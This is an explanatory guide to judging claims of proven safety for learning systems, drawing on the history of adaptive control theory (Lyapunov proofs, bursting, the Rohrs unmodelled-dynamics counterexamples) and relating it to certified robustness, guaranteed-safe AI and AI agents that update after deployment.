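# How to scrutinize claims of provable safety for learning systems

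## What a safety guarantee for a learning system says

A learning system is a machine or program whose behaviour depends on parameters, which are numbers that an algorithm sets from data. Engineers and computer scientists can sometimes prove that such a system has a stated property, such as that an aircraft returns to level flight after a gust, or that a small change to a photograph will not change the label a neural network gives it. When the property concerns avoiding harm, people call the proof a safety guarantee. The proof is about a mathematical description of the system, so whether the machine itself has the property depends on how closely the description fits the machine and its environment.

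Control theory, the engineering discipline of steering physical systems by measurement and correction, has a long record of safety proofs and of arguments about their value. Some of these proofs concern controllers that learn while they run, so studying them is useful practice before examining safety claims about artificial intelligence.

### Plants, controllers and adaptation

The plant is control engineers' term for the physical system they want to steer, such as an aircraft or a motor. The controller is the device or program that reads measurements from the plant and sends commands back to it. Together they form a closed loop, because each one's output is the other's input.

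A closed loop can misbehave even when both of its parts work perfectly. In a shower with a long pipe, the bather feels cold water and turns up the heat, feels no change and turns it up further, and then the water scalds. The trouble comes from how the parts are connected and the delay between them. Engineers therefore ask whether a loop is stable, meaning roughly that a small disturbance dies away instead of growing. A weaker property, boundedness, requires only that the signals in the loop stay within some limit, however large.

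An adaptive controller changes its own parameters while running, in response to measurements, whereas an ordinary controller keeps them fixed. The idea took hold in the 1950s with autopilots, because high-performance aircraft met such varied conditions that fixed parameters would have confined them to a small range of flight (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021, *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*). One early method, the MIT rule, adjusted the parameters step by step to reduce the error. It is a gradient algorithm, like those that train neural networks today. Engineers then found that the rule could make a control loop unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged well behind the measurement.

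Engineers built and flew early adaptive controllers before analysing them. *Adaptive Control* (2018), a set of lecture slides, calls those years the "brave era" ("Develop an idea, hack a system and fly it!") and lists the crash of an X-15 rocket plane in November 1967 among the disasters in flight tests. From the mid-1960s, researchers began to design the learning rules around proofs of stability. By the early 1980s they had good theorems, but also evidence that controllers covered by those theorems could fail under small disturbances or unmodelled dynamics (behaviour of the real plant, usually fast, that the model leaves out).

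This second stage makes the field a precedent for claims about AI, because the theorems were correct and the dispute was over what they meant for a machine. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, reviews the best-known failures and argues that engineers need explanations and remedies for them before they can have confidence in the technology. His list includes a counterexample by Rohrs and colleagues that he says "attempted to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms". So both critics and the people proving theorems sometimes overreached.

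### From a proof to a machine

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) provides a vocabulary for describing the gap between a theorem and the machine it is about. The paper surveys 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, which are physical machines, such as cars or drones, that software controls through sensors and motors. To extract 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions from those papers, Li and colleagues had to define both terms.

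Their definitions start from the real system and the conditions it meets in operation, such as the weather, network delays or people's behaviour. They also start from two things the designer works with: the mathematical model and the materials that went into the design, such as training data or a pre-trained neural network.

- An abstract guarantee is a property, true or false, of the model together with the design materials. A designer can establish it by proof or computation without going near the machine.
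- An operational guarantee is a statement about the real system in its real environment. It has to be falsifiable, which means that some possible observation would show it to be wrong.
- An assumption is a condition linking the two sides. It must be possible for the condition to hold and possible for it to fail.

The three fit together in one implication:

**the model has the property, and the assumptions hold ⇒ the deployed system has the property**

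Li and colleagues illustrate the middle term with "no distribution shift", the assumption that what the system observes in use follows the same statistical pattern as the data used to train and calibrate it. This assumption is meaningful because a statistical test can detect violations. Li and colleagues exclude statements like "the environment behaves reasonably" because no observation could contradict them.

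Proving the theorem more carefully, or having a computer check every line, only makes it more certain that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. It doesn't show that the assumptions match the real system, and they hardly ever match perfectly. Anderson and Gevers put this first among the field's difficulties in *Fundamental Problems in Adaptive Control*, writing that models of plants "may be very accurate but are virtually never exact".

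If an assumption behind the guarantee fails, the proof no longer gives a reason to believe that the deployed system has the property, but the system may still have it. A critic who finds a false assumption has therefore removed the support for a claim of safety. Showing that the system is unsafe takes a further argument or a demonstration.

### A controller that learns, and its proof

A very small adaptive controller is enough to see all this at work. Let x be a single quantity that the designer wants to bring to zero, such as the deviation of a motor's speed from its setting. Write x' for the rate at which x changes. The plant is

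x' = ax + u

where u is the controller's command and a is a constant that the designer does not know. If a is positive, then without control any deviation feeds on itself and grows exponentially. The controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation:

u = -kx

The number k is the gain, the strength of the push. Substituting the command into the plant gives x' = (a - k)x, so any fixed gain larger than a would make the deviation die away. A designer who does not know a cannot pick such a gain with certainty. The adaptive controller therefore raises the gain for as long as a deviation remains:

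k' = x²

Testing cases one at a time cannot prove that this works for every value of a and every starting point. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function, a single nonnegative number calculated from the current state of the loop and chosen so that it cannot increase as the loop runs. For example, a ball rolling in a bowl with friction may move in a complicated way, but its energy only goes down, so it can never climb higher than its starting energy allows.

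For this loop, take any constant k* larger than a, and let

V = x²/2 + (k - k*)²/2

The first part measures how far the deviation is from zero, the second how far the gain is from k*. The constant k* appears only in the proof. The controller does not use it, and nobody has to know its value. The rate of change of V is

V' = x·x' + (k - k*)·k'

= (a - k)x² + (k - k*)x²

= -(k* - a)x²

The terms containing k cancel, which is why the learning rule is x². Since k* is larger than a, V' is never positive, so V never rises above its starting value. Each of its two parts stays below that value too, so x and k are both bounded.

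It remains to show that x goes to zero. The gain never falls, because x² is never negative, and a quantity that never falls and stays bounded must settle at some finite value. The total rise in k equals the area under the curve of x² over time, so that area is finite. Could x still jump away from zero again and again, in ever briefer spikes? Only if it could change ever faster, and it cannot: x' = (a - k)x, and everything on the right is bounded. So x tends to zero. (Mathematicians know this last step as Barbalat's lemma.)

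A single controller, with no tuning, brings x to zero for every a and from every starting point. *Funnel control* (Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan, 2023) reaches the same conclusion by integrating the equations directly, and gives a formula for checking it by hand. With a = 1, a starting deviation of 1 and a starting gain of 0, the formula reduces to x² = 1 + 2k - k². The deviation first grows to about 1.41 as the gain rises to 1, then shrinks to zero as the gain approaches about 2.41.

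If the same plant starts from a deviation of 3, the gain ends near 4.16. The final gain depends on where the loop started as well as on a, so a cannot be determined from the final gain alone. The controller works without identifying the plant. Annaswamy and Fradkov make the same point about adaptive control in general, that a controller can track its target well even when its parameter estimates have not converged to the true values.

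Now put the example into the implication. The model is the equation x' = ax + u, and the abstract guarantee is that x tends to zero and k stays bounded. One of the assumptions is that nothing except u pushes on the plant from outside. Berger and colleagues show what happens when something does. They take a = 0 and add a disturbance d(t), so that x' = u + d(t), with

d(t) = 3 - (10 + 9t) / (3(1 + t)^(4/3))

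This is a modest push that never exceeds 3 and slowly levels off towards it. From x = 1 and k = 0 the exact solution is

x = (1 + t)^(-1/3) and k = 3((1 + t)^(1/3) - 1)

The deviation still goes to zero, but the gain keeps growing, reaching 27 at time 999 and 297 at time 999,999. The product kx has to approach 3 to counter the constant disturbance of 3, so k has to grow without limit as x shrinks to zero. Berger and colleagues judge the controller impractical under such a disturbance. They fix this by not raising the gain while the deviation is within a tolerance chosen in advance. The gain then stays bounded under any bounded disturbance, but the deviation is guaranteed only to approach the tolerance band, not zero.

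So one failed assumption made half of the guarantee false and left the other half true, and someone who watched only x would have seen nothing wrong.

Writing the plant as x' = ax + u, with a plus sign, also assumes that the designer knows which way a command pushes the measurement. Berger and colleagues treat the more general plant x' = ax + bu with measured output y = cx, and their proof requires the same knowledge, in the form of a condition that the product cb is positive. If the motor is wired backwards, so that x' = ax - u, the loop becomes x' = (a + k)x. Every increase in the gain k then makes the deviation grow faster, and the growing deviation raises the gain.

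### Where the precedent fits AI, and where it is weaker

Certified robustness is one of two lines of AI research that make claims of the same form. Researchers try to prove that no change to an input below a stated size, called the certified radius, will alter a classifier's answer. The checkable proof is called a certificate. Applying an image classifier's certificate to a car's camera requires assuming that the dirt and glare the camera will meet change the image by less than the radius.

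Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals in which more general AI systems would each come with a proof that their actions have only acceptable effects, relative to a mathematical description of how those actions affect the world. The model in the implication then has to cover every part of the world the system can affect.

Some researchers want to apply control theory directly to AI safety. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that it should be central to the field because much of the current evidence for safety comes from tests under particular conditions, without proofs that cover wider ones. Perrier's worked example shows how much such a proof would have to assume. It treats a language model's parameters as the state to control, and a safety score, such as a measure of toxic output, as a known linear function of those parameters plus random noise. Textbook methods apply under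 these assumptions. Perrier rightly presents the example as a toy, because designers of real language models don't have that known function, or anything like the equations of flight that aircraft designers start from.

The comparison is also weaker because most deployed neural networks do not learn as they run. Developers freeze a network's parameters, usually called weights, after training. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes this as normal for AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks), whose weights are fixed at deployment and seldom, if ever, change afterwards. A frozen network has no gain that can grow without bound, and proofs about it concern one fixed function, so the central difficulty of adaptive control does not arise.

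A system can still change after its weights are frozen. Tablan and colleagues gave agents an external memory that stored short written rules after each task. On simulated banking tasks, the stored corrections raised the success rate of one model, Claude Sonnet 5, from about 25 to 40 per cent without changing its weights. The three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, but a program graded nearly all the tasks by comparing the final database with a known correct answer, which left little room for lenient grading. A guarantee that covered only the network would not cover the agent with its memory, which behaved differently.

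Developers also replace the weights from time to time. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how deployed models go through successive versions, and cite evidence that training on new tasks can erode a model's earlier safety training. They also survey newer methods that update weights during use, which would bring AI much closer to the adaptive controller. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) names "loss of certification" as the main drawback of such updates in deployment. It uses "certification" more loosely than mathematicians use "certificate", to include benchmark reports and security reviews, but the problem is the same because all of that evidence applies to one particular set of weights, which the update changes.

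People are the other weak point in the comparison. A motor follows the same physical law whichever controller is attached to it, but chatbot users change what they ask once they see how the chatbot answers, and a few search for inputs that defeat its safeguards. Li and colleagues define the environment to include human behaviour, so a guarantee that depends on that behaviour needs an assumption about it. Such assumptions were among the rarest in their sample of 104 papers, partly because the survey excluded research on human-machine interaction, so those papers offer few examples of how to write one.

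## Read the theorem: which property is proved, and how large is the bound

The first step in judging a claim of proven safety is to find the theorem and write out what it covers. The proof supports only the formal statement in the body of the paper, with its conditions, which may be narrower than a phrase like "guaranteed stability" in the abstract. The words to watch in that statement are the quantifiers, "for every" and "there is", and their order matters.

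A theorem that Goodwin and colleagues proved around 1980, and that Annaswamy and Fradkov restate, makes a good exercise. It concerns a plant that a computer measures and commands at regular steps. The designer does not know the plant's coefficients, but does know how long a command takes to act and how many past values the plant's equation involves. Nothing disturbs the plant, and keeping its output on target never requires ever-growing commands. Under these and a few further conditions, the output and the command stay bounded, and the output converges to the target. Written out in full, the claim of boundedness is:

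**for every such plant, every starting state and every bounded target, there is a number M that the output and the command never exceed**

Because M comes last, it may depend on everything before it. Another plant or starting state may need a larger M, and the theorem gives no value for any of them. Putting "there is a number M" at the front would make a much stronger claim, that a single M works for every plant and starting state. Knowing that for every flood there is a high enough wall doesn't tell a town how high to build, because it has to build before it knows which flood is coming.

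### When there is no theorem

Whitaker and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced the MIT rule in 1958 without a theorem to support it. They wanted a control system to respond like a reference model, a set of equations that gives the ideal response to a command. The slides of *Adaptive Control* quote Whitaker's aim of minimising the difference between the two responses "under all operational conditions". They date the first test flights, on an F-101A fighter, to the summer of 1961.

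Write e for that difference and θ for a controller parameter. The rule is

θ' = -g · e · ∂e/∂θ

The last factor is the sensitivity of the error to the parameter. The rule therefore moves θ in the direction that would reduce e² if θ then stayed fixed, and the constant g sets the speed. The idea is sensible, but θ keeps changing while the plant is still responding to earlier values of θ.

Anderson gives a simple case where this is fatal. Let the reference input be a constant R, and let the plant obey

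y'' + ay' + by = kp · θ · R

where kp is a gain that the designer does not know. (Engineers write this plant as 1/(s² + as + b), multiplied by kp.) The reference model obeys the same equation with km · R on the right, so the ideal setting is θ = km/kp. The sensitivity involves the unknown kp, but it is proportional to the model's output, so designers use that output in its place. With a constant input, the model's output settles at a multiple of km · R. Once g has absorbed the multiple, the rule becomes θ' = -g · km · R · e. Subtracting the model's equation from the plant's and differentiating once gives

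e''' + ae'' + be' + g · km · kp · R² · e = 0

The Routh–Hurwitz criterion, a standard test of whether solutions of such equations grow, then yields Anderson's condition for instability:

g · km · kp · R² > ab

With a, b, km and kp all equal to 1 and g equal to 0.5, the loop is stable for any input below about 1.41. The error dies away in every test with an input of 1, but oscillates and grows with an input of 2. Nothing in the reasoning behind the rule suggests that the size of the input matters, and the stability condition contains kp, which the controller was meant to work without knowing.

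If a claim has no theorem behind it, the evidence consists of tests, and a reader should ask which quantities the tests varied. Researchers can also supply the missing analysis, as they did when they redesigned the MIT rule around a Lyapunov function. For the first-order plant in *Adaptive Control*, the new rule differs from the old one only in leaving out a filter on each of two signals. Annaswamy and Fradkov observe that the quantity behind the MIT rule was, in hindsight, only part of a Lyapunov function, because it included the error but not the parameter's distance from its correct value. Including that distance made the awkward terms cancel in the previous section's scalar example.

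### How large is the bound?

If a theorem proves boundedness, the reader still has to find out how large the signals can become. Anderson remarks that such theorems would allow a current of a million amperes in a 10-watt motor. Anderson and Gevers list the same danger, extremely large signals before the controller converges, as one of the field's three fundamental problems.

For the scalar controller the size can be worked out exactly. The plant was x' = ax + u, with command u = -kx and learning rule k' = x². With a starting gain of zero, the identity that Berger and colleagues derive becomes

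x² = x(0)² + 2ak - k²

The gain k rises from zero, and the right-hand side is largest when k reaches a. The peak deviation is therefore

√(x(0)² + a²)

With a = 10 and a starting deviation of 0.01, the deviation climbs to 10, a thousand times its initial value, in about three-quarters of a time unit. The command reaches about 130 shortly afterwards. The deviation then falls to zero and the gain settles near 20, as the theorem requires.

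Starting closer to zero doesn't help. From a deviation of one millionth, the peak is still 10, because the gain barely moves until the deviation is large enough to drive it. No single bound covers all the plants in the theorem, since a can be any number and the peak is at least a when a is positive. A designer who knows that a is at most 10 can calculate the worst peak in advance, or start the gain at 10 so that the deviation never rises.

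The calculation also depends on the controller being able to apply any command it calculates, a condition that is easy to miss. If the motor's drive can deliver no more than 50, then once the deviation passes 5, the plant's own push, ax, exceeds 50 and the deviation grows forever. Berger and colleagues point out that their own method, funnel control, also implicitly assumes unconstrained inputs.

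Funnel control gives a numerical bound on the error. According to Berger and colleagues, early work on controllers of this type dealt almost entirely with eventual behaviour, and Miller and Davison's 1991 method was the exception. In funnel control, which dates from 2002, the designer sets a band around the target, usually narrowing with time, and the controller raises its gain steeply as the error nears the edge. The theorem guarantees that the error stays inside the band from the start. It also guarantees that the command is bounded, but doesn't give a numerical value for that bound.

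*Robust Hybrid-Gain Control with Prescribed Transient Performance* (2026) acknowledges this for a related design. One factor in its command grows like e^(ξ²), where ξ is a rescaled error that increases towards the edge of the band. Going from ξ = 1 to ξ = 3 multiplies that factor by about 3,000. The paper describes the command as bounded along each trajectory "but not uniformly in the initial condition", meaning that each starting point has its own limit, but no single limit covers them all. It adds that a practical version would need a cap on the command or a gain reshaped near the edge. However, its guarantee is for the loop without a cap, so an engineer who adds one needs a further argument to show that the guarantee still holds.

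Earlier researchers had proved that a standard model reference adaptive controller produces bounded signals when its inputs are bounded. In a linear system, that would also imply a bounded gain, meaning that the response never exceeds a fixed multiple of the input. An adaptive loop is not linear, so the implication fails, and doubling a disturbance might multiply its effect a hundredfold. In *Revisiting Model Reference Adaptive Control*, Shahab and Miller recently proved a bound with three parts. The first is proportional to the starting state and decays exponentially. The second adds up past inputs and disturbances, giving less weight to older ones. The third is a constant that depends on a setting in the learning rule.

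To get a bound that holds uniformly, the proof assumes that the unknown parameters lie in a known, bounded set, just as the designer above had to know that a was at most 10. The result shows how the response scales with each cause, which the word "bounded" alone does not. An engineer who wants a figure in amperes would still have to work it out, because at least one step of the proof asserts that a constant exists without giving its value.

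### Bursting

Anderson describes an adaptive controller that runs well for a week, suddenly breaks into oscillation, and then recovers. Engineers call this bursting. Anderson had analysed it twenty years earlier in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985), and Annaswamy and Fradkov retell an example from that work. The plant moves in steps:

next y = a·y + b·u

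The controller has two adjustable parameters and a target y*:

u = -θ1·y + θ2·y*

To put in figures, let a and b both be 1 and hold the target at 1. The loop is then

next y = (1 - θ1)·y + θ2

The ideal setting is θ1 = θ2 = 1, which puts the output on target in one step. But if the output is already at 1, any pair with θ1 = θ2 keeps it there.

1. With a constant target and a constant output, the measurements reveal only the difference between the two parameters. Every point on the line θ1 = θ2 fits them equally well.
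2. Small disturbances nudge the parameters along the line. The output stays close to 1, so an operator sees nothing wrong.
3. At each step the loop multiplies any deviation from the target by 1 - θ1. Once θ1 passes 2, this factor is below -1 and the loop is unstable. At θ1 = 2.2 a deviation of 0.001 flips sign at every step, grows by a fifth each time, and exceeds 1 after 38 steps.
4. The oscillation makes the measurements varied, and varied measurements are enough to tell θ1 and θ2 apart.
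5. The learning rule moves the parameters back to a stable part of the line. The oscillation dies, the measurements become uninformative again, and the drift resumes.

The condition that rules this out is persistent excitation: input varied enough, for long enough, that the unknown parameters can be identified from measurements. For the precise definition, collect the signals that multiply the parameters into a vector φ, which here is (-y, y*). The vector is persistently exciting if there are positive numbers T and α such that, for every time t,

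∫ φφᵀ dτ ≥ αI, integrating from t to t + T

In words, for every direction in parameter space, the squared component of φ in that direction must add up to at least α over every window of length T. In the example, φ is stuck at (-1, 1), which has no component in the direction (1, 1), the direction in which the parameters drift. *Adaptive Control* explains that a constant signal provides enough excitation to determine one parameter, and a sinusoid enough to determine two.

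Persistent excitation makes the estimates converge when there is no disturbance. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that, with a disturbance, the signals stay bounded if the level of excitation exceeds a certain multiple of the disturbance's size. But the definition requires excitation in every future window of time, and a controller that works well tends to remove the variation that provides it. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (2026) describes how the parameters of controllers that damp vibrations in flexible structures start to drift once the vibration is small, because little excitation remains.

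*Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) proves that, for a wide class of learning rules, a disturbance of any size, however small, can cause a burst of error. An example with one parameter shows how. Suppose a measurement equals wθ plus a disturbance, where w is a known signal and the true θ is 1. While w varies within 0.01 of zero, let the disturbance equal 2w, so that it never exceeds 0.02. The measurements are then exactly those of an undisturbed system with θ = 3, and any competent learning rule converges to 3. Now let w jump to 10. The prediction is 30, the plant's contribution is 10, and the error is about 20. A disturbance ten times smaller causes the same error if w is also ten times smaller during the quiet period. The size of the burst depends on how wrong the parameter can be and how large w can get, and hardly at all on the size of the disturbance. Tsakalis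 also shows that unmodelled dynamics, which feature in the well-known simulations by Rohrs and colleagues, can take the place of the disturbance.

His simulation of an adaptive controller works on this principle. The plant is y' = u + d, where d is a disturbance of at most 0.5, and the command is u = θ1·r + θ2·y, where r is the reference input. The correct value of θ2 is -1. For 85 time units the reference is small and the disturbance equals -5y, which acts as extra damping. The learning rule compensates by moving θ2 towards 4. Then the disturbance stops and the reference jumps to 1, leaving a loop close to y' = r + 4y, which is unstable. The output bursts before the parameters recover, and the cycle repeats. The controller confines θ2 to the range from -4 to 4 throughout, so the parameters stay bounded even during the bursts.

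In this negative result, Tsakalis proved that for every limit on the disturbance, some combination of signals produces a burst. He constructed the disturbance to mislead the learning rule, and did not show whether ordinary noise also causes bursts, or how often. The result does mean that no learning rule in the class he defines can guarantee small peak errors for all inputs. Such a guarantee needs either an assumption about excitation or a different kind of rule.

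Tsakalis also explains why many positive theorems did not reveal the problem. They bound the root-mean-square error, a kind of average over time that a rare burst barely changes. If the error is 100 for one second and zero for the rest of the week, the root-mean-square error for that week is about 0.13.

Bursting also occurs in newer algorithms. *MHE under parametric uncertainty* (2023) examines moving horizon estimation, which estimates a system's current state from a sliding window of recent measurements. When the method also estimates an unknown parameter and informative data are scarce, the parameter estimate drifts. Each time informative data arrive, the error in the estimated state is larger. The paper's remedy is to penalise departures from a fixed prior guess of the parameter.

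### Remedies and their conditions

*Challenges of adaptive control*, a later review, describes bursting and the failures of the MIT rule as problems that engineers now understand and can mitigate. But each remedy changes either what the designer must know or what the theorem guarantees.

The most direct remedy is to vary the reference signal so that the measurements stay informative, but the controller must then keep disturbing a plant it is supposed to hold steady. Feldbaum described this conflict in 1960 under the name dual control. The controller has to probe an uncertain plant to learn about it, while being cautious enough to control it.

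A dead zone takes the opposite approach and stops learning whenever the error is small enough to be noise. The tolerance band that Berger and colleagues added to the scalar controller is one example. The designer needs an upper limit on the disturbance and has to accept some lasting error. In Tsakalis's simulation, a dead zone of 0.6 greatly reduced the bursts, but with the reference at 1 the peak error was still close to 2. The protection also depends on the plant staying the same. If the true parameters change slowly during a quiet period, the change doesn't show up in the error, and Tsakalis proves that a burst can follow when the signals become more active, even with no disturbance.

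Other designers restrict the parameter values. Projection keeps them inside a set chosen beforehand, which prevents bursts only if every point in the set gives a stable loop. Tsakalis's set included points that did not. When he used the measurements to shrink the set as the controller ran, the bursts became smaller and the error still converged to zero while there was no disturbance. That method needs a bound on the disturbance at every moment, including the effects of the starting state. If the bound is wrong, the measurements can become inconsistent with one another and the algorithm has to restart.

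Leakage steadily pulls the parameters back towards a preset value, at the risk of a permanent bias. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* instead proposes freezing the parameters once a running average of the vibration falls below a threshold. The controller then has fixed gains, which prevents drift but leaves it unable to adapt to changes in the structure while the parameters are frozen.

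### Questions to put to a theorem

- Does the property hold from the start, or only eventually? Phrases such as "as t tends to infinity" and "asymptotically" leave the early behaviour open. So does a statement that the squared errors have a finite sum, because a finite sum can contain one enormous error.

- From which starting points does it hold? A global result covers all of them. A local one covers those close enough to the desired state, often without a figure for "close enough", and some results hold only for initial conditions that the designer has chosen.

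- Does the theorem give a number, or only say that one exists? If there is a formula, put in the worst plant that the theorem allows. If there is only "a constant", find out what it depends on and whether anybody will know those quantities before the machine is switched on.

- Is the property proved the harm that people fear? Annaswamy and Fradkov write of "guaranteed safe behavior" before learning is complete, but the theorems they cite for it establish bounded signals and a tracking error that tends to zero. For the 10-watt motor, the harm is a burnt winding. The statement to look for is that the current never exceeds, say, two amperes, starting from the moment of switching on.

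## List the assumptions and find those that no deployment meets

Once a reader knows which property a theorem establishes, the next step is to list the theorem's assumptions and ask whether any real machine satisfies them. Most assumptions hold in some deployments and fail in others, but a few fail in all of them. Control engineers spent much of the 1980s arguing about one such assumption.

The argument grew out of Charles Rohrs's doctoral work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He and his colleagues took adaptive controllers that other researchers had recently proved stable, simulated them with a slightly more realistic plant, and found that the loop could go unstable. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) contains the final version of the argument.

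### Relative degree

Engineers write a linear plant as a ratio of two polynomials in s, where s stands for differentiation with respect to time. The relative degree is the degree of the denominator minus the degree of the numerator. It equals the number of times you must differentiate the output before the command appears in the equation. For the scalar plant x' = ax + u, with output x, it is 1 because the command u directly affects the first derivative of x. For the position of a car it is 2 because the engine's force affects the acceleration, the second derivative of position.

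The stability proofs of the late 1970s required the designer to know the relative degree exactly and an upper limit on the degree of the transfer function's denominator. For discrete-time controllers, like the one in the theorem of Goodwin and colleagues, the designer must instead know the delay, as a whole number of steps, which corresponds to the relative degree. The textbook *Adaptive Control: Algorithms, Analysis and Applications* gives a similar list, adds that the designer knows whether a command raises or lowers the output, and calls the result the "ideal case".

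These conditions look mild, but every component between the command and the measurement responds with some lag, and each lag raises the relative degree. In the example that Rohrs and colleagues used, the designer believes that the plant is

2/(s + 1), which means y' = -y + 2u

The real plant is this multiplied by

229/(s² + 30s + 229)

For slow signals, s is small and the extra factor is close to 1, so a designer who tests the plant with slow commands will hardly notice it. But the relative degree is 3, while the designer believes it is 1. Adding the missing factor to the model would not solve the problem, because still faster dynamics would remain. In his thesis, *Adaptive Control in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs (1982) argued that real plants always contain such dynamics and small delays, so the relative degree has no upper limit.

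The proofs need the condition because of phase. If the command is a sine wave, the output of a linear plant settles into a sine wave of the same frequency that lags behind it. For 2/(s + 1), the lag never reaches 90 degrees, a quarter of a cycle, so on average the output moves the way the command pushes it. Engineers call a stable system strictly positive real if, roughly, its phase stays within 90 degrees at every frequency. With the neglected factor included, the lag reaches 180 degrees at 16.1 radians per second, so the output falls when the command rises and a correction pushes the output the wrong way.

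In the proof for the scalar controller, the terms containing k cancelled because the command entered x' directly. If there is any lag between the command and x', those terms no longer cancel. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) made the general point that small "parasitic" time constants can destroy the positive-real property.

### Two routes to instability

The controller in the example has two adjustable parameters:

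u = k_y·y + k_r·r

Here r is the reference input. The reference model is 3/(s + 3), and e is the difference between the plant's output and the model's. The learning rules are

k_y' = -y·e and k_r' = -r·e

If the designer's plant were the real one, k_y = -1 and k_r = 1.5 would match the model exactly.

Both rules multiply the error by a signal and integrate the product. The controller then multiplies the result by the same signal to form the command. Rohrs and colleagues asked what this sequence does to an oscillation. Let the signal be w = b + c·sin ωt and the error e = a·sin(ωt + φ). The product of the two has an average value of ½ac·cos φ, and integrating a constant average gives a ramp. Apart from sign, the parameter therefore contains the term

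½ac·cos φ · t

and the command contains

½ac²·cos φ · t · sin ωt

If a = 0.1, c = 1 and φ = 0, the parameter moves by 10 in 200 seconds, although the error never exceeds 0.1.

Rohrs and colleagues proved that two operators inside the controller, one from the error to the parameter and one from the error to the command, have infinite gain. This means that the output's size can exceed any fixed multiple of the input's size.

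Infinite gain is harmless in the ideal case because the two properties combined in the stability proof hold at any gain. The plant is positive real, and the learning rule is passive, which means roughly that it cannot feed more energy into the loop than it has received. Once neglected dynamics make the plant no longer positive real, instability can develop in two ways.

The phase route needs an oscillation near 16.1 radians per second. At that frequency, the plant inverts the growing term in the command and the controller inverts it again, so the term reinforces itself. The oscillation grows steadily until the gain around the loop exceeds 1, and then everything grows very fast.

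The drift route works at other frequencies too, including zero. A lasting error pushes a parameter in one direction until it reaches a value that would make the loop unstable even if learning stopped. The Routh–Hurwitz criterion gives that value for this plant. With k_y held fixed, the loop's behaviour depends on the polynomial

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 - 458k_y

and the loop is stable only while k_y lies between 0.5 and about -17.03.

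### The simulations

Rohrs and colleagues started each simulation from k_y = -0.65 and k_r = 1.14, values at which the loop would be stable if the parameters stayed fixed. They added the disturbance in the table to the measured output.

| Reference input | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable, by the phase route |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability |
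| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable, by the phase route |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | unstable, by the drift route |
| 0 | 3.0 | unstable, by the drift route |

With the first reference input, the loop failed within 20 seconds, while the parameters were still well inside the range where the loop is stable if they are held fixed. The larger input at 8 radians per second did not make the loop fail, because the lag there is only 133 degrees. Rohrs and colleagues accepted that a designer can avoid the first failure by restricting the reference input. The designer would lose little by doing so here, because the reference model passes only about 18 per cent of a signal at 16.1 radians per second.

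Disturbances are more serious because the designer doesn't choose them. When Rohrs and colleagues reduced the damping of the neglected factor, making it 100/(s² + 8s + 100), a disturbance of 0.1 sin 8t caused failure in about the same time as the larger one in the table. They also reported that filtering the measured output left the problem unchanged, and that filtering the error only lowered the frequency of the input that destabilised the loop.

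The last row of the table can be checked by hand. With the reference at zero, the model's output is zero and the error is simply the measured output. Writing k for -k_y turns the controller into u = -ky with k' = y², which is the scalar controller whose gain grew forever under a disturbance. For slow signals the plant multiplies commands by 2, so the measured output settles at 3/(1 + 2k). Then

k' = 9/(1 + 2k)²

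and integrating gives

(1 + 2k)³ = 54t + 2.3³

The gain reaches 17.03 after about 800 seconds. Over that time the measured output shrinks from about 1.3 to 0.09, so an operator watching it would think the controller was improving until the failure. In the earlier example the plant had no fast dynamics, and the growing gain never made the loop unstable.

Rohrs and colleagues stressed that drift leads to instability "no matter how small" the disturbance, as long as it persists. They added that the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance. By the formula above, a constant disturbance of 0.3 would cause failure after about 22 hours, and one of 0.03 after about three months. Those figures matter to an engineer deciding whether to restart a machine every night.

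### How far the critics' conclusion reached

Rohrs and his colleagues narrowed a sweeping conclusion over three years. In the thesis, Rohrs concluded that engineers could not use any of the algorithms with confidence, "because instability will set in with a high probability". Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) repeated this in a conference paper, *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, writing that the physical system "will eventually become unstable". The following April, in a report with the same title as the 1985 paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) changed "will set in" to "can result".

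The 1985 paper says only that instability "is likely to result" when the algorithms, as presented in the literature, are used on plants with unmodelled dynamics. It says engineers can use the algorithms if a known stable controller, or some other "safety net", can take over.

The evidence also changed. The thesis lists a simulation with a constant disturbance of 3.0 × 10⁻⁶, a millionth of the later figure. In the 1983 report, Rohrs and colleagues thank Bernie Cyr and Peter Kokotovic for finding errors in the earlier simulations. They do not specify the errors, but the formula above suggests the discrepancy was large, since this plant would need about 25 million years to reach the limit under a disturbance of 3.0 × 10⁻⁶.

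The 1983 report also predicted instability for a reference input at any frequency where some steady error remains. But its simulation at 8 radians per second, where the two parameters cannot remove the error completely, showed no instability. The 1985 paper's list of conclusions omits the prediction.

In a commentary at the end of the 1985 paper, Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher in adaptive control, accepted the simulations but attributed the instability to a lack of persistent excitation, because a constant reference cannot determine two parameters. For this plant, every pair on the line k_y + k_r = 0.5 makes the output equal to a constant reference. The starting and ideal values both lie almost exactly on that line. A disturbance can push the parameters along it until k_y passes -17.03.

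Åström's remedy was to use a reference signal containing a sine wave of low enough frequency and large enough amplitude. If the designer cannot choose the reference signal, the controller can monitor it and, when the data are poor, either add a test signal or stop learning. Åström summed up the principle as "don't fit a model to bad data" and reported that several practical systems already did something like this.

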